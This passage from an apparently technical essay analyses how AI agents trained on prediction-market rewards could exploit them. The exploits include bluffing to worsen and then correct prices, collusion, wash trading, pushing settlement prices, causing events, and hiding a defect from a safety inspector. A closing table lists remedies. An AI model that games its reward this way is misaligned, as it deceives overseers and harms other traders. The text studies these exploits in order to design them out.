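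Cost matters less in training, where the reward is only a number, but the developer still has to specify the better outcome for every question. This is easy for a project or a bank run but inappropriate for an election, because a bonus for one candidate's victory would give the agent a reason to campaign. Even for the project, a bonus for success rewards any method of achieving it, including hiding a defect from a safety inspector.

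### Paying for a more accurate market

A developer who wants better market prices, and not just private forecasts, could let the agent trade and reward it for how much each trade improves the price's score. This works as intended if the agent trades only once, but an agent that can trade again can earn more by making the price worse and then correcting it.

In the coin game, suppose Alice has tails and earns the reduction in the price's Brier score from each of her trades. The price opens at 0.25, and she knows it should be 0. If she corrects it immediately, she earns 0.25², or 0.0625. If she instead raises it to 0.50, she loses 0.1875. Half the time Bob has heads, believes her and raises the price to 1, and she earns 1 by bringing it down to 0. Her expected total is 0.3125, five times what she earns by correcting the price immediately, and the price closes at 0 either way.

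The Brier score is worse than the logarithmic score at encouraging honesty when forecasters can return to the market. Ban proves that if these forecasters have normally distributed errors, paying for improvements in the Brier score never makes honesty the best strategy. Paying for improvements in the logarithmic score does when the correlation is moderate.

One solution is to reward every trader for the accuracy of the closing price, no matter who improved it. Alice then receives the same reward whether she bluffs or not. Ban analyses a similar rule, in which every forecaster receives the final forecast's score, and shows that it makes them honest. However, it also rewards people who contribute nothing and gives nobody a reason to act quickly. In training, a developer could discourage delay by scoring the price every hour. But if several attempts traded in the same market, they would all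 get the same reward, leaving no differences for GRPO to learn from, so each attempt would need its own simulated market. The rule would also reward traders who made the price accurate by changing the event.

### What a fixed set of questions leaves out

The main argument for keeping a live profit reward is that it encourages an agent to decide for itself what to investigate. With a fixed question set, someone else has already decided. Turtel and colleagues built theirs from news events and removed questions without a clear answer, so the model never had to notice anything that had gone unreported. It also saw only the evidence supplied with each question. An honest trader profits only by finding wrong prices, which gives it a reason to look for neglected questions and new evidence.

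But it does so only where there is money to be made. Correcting one of the price errors that Rasooly and Rozzi created on Manifold was worth about 10 cents, no matter how useful the forecast might have been. The largest profits may come from public news, as they did for the trader who read the announcement first.

A developer could keep some of the incentive to search without letting the agent trade. The agent would choose its own questions from live markets and privately forecast a probability for each. Its reward would be the logarithmic score of its forecast minus that of the market price an hour later, multiplied by 100. The delay would remove most of the reward for spotting out-of-date prices, except in markets where nobody trades for hours. If the agent forecast 99% after reading an announcement and the market reached 99% within the hour, it would earn nothing. If it had found evidence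 for 80% and the market was still at 50% an hour later, its expected reward would be 19.3, the same as in the LMSR. The agent would need to be unable to influence the later price, or it could earn more by making that price less accurate.

The following table sets out the remedies for each exploit.

| Exploit | Market rule | Change to the reward | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing and false forecasts | Bans on spoofing and misleading statements | Cut the reward when a detector recognises manipulation, or score private forecasts | One simulation of a detector, in which the other traders still lost heavily |
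| Delay and bluffing | Smaller payments for later trades | Score one private forecast per question | Theory |
| Tacit collusion | Hide past prices from the agents | Score each agent's own forecasts, and check for punishment by forcing one trading agent to deviate | Simulations; hiding prices does not help when poor learning is the cause |
| Races to trade on news | Batch auctions | Compare the forecast with a later price | Measured cost of races in stock markets; theory for the later price |
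| Wash trading and drained subsidies | Fees, and liquidity-sensitive pricing to limit the sponsor's loss | Exclude bonuses and trading rewards from the agent's profit | Calculation; suspicious Polymarket accounts typically lost money on their trades |
| Pushing a settlement price | Settlement on an average price | Charge the agent for its losses in every market | Before-and-after data from a live market for averaging; calculation for the reward |
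| Causing the event | Position limits and the US listing standard | Train on past events, or add a bonus for the better outcome | Theory |
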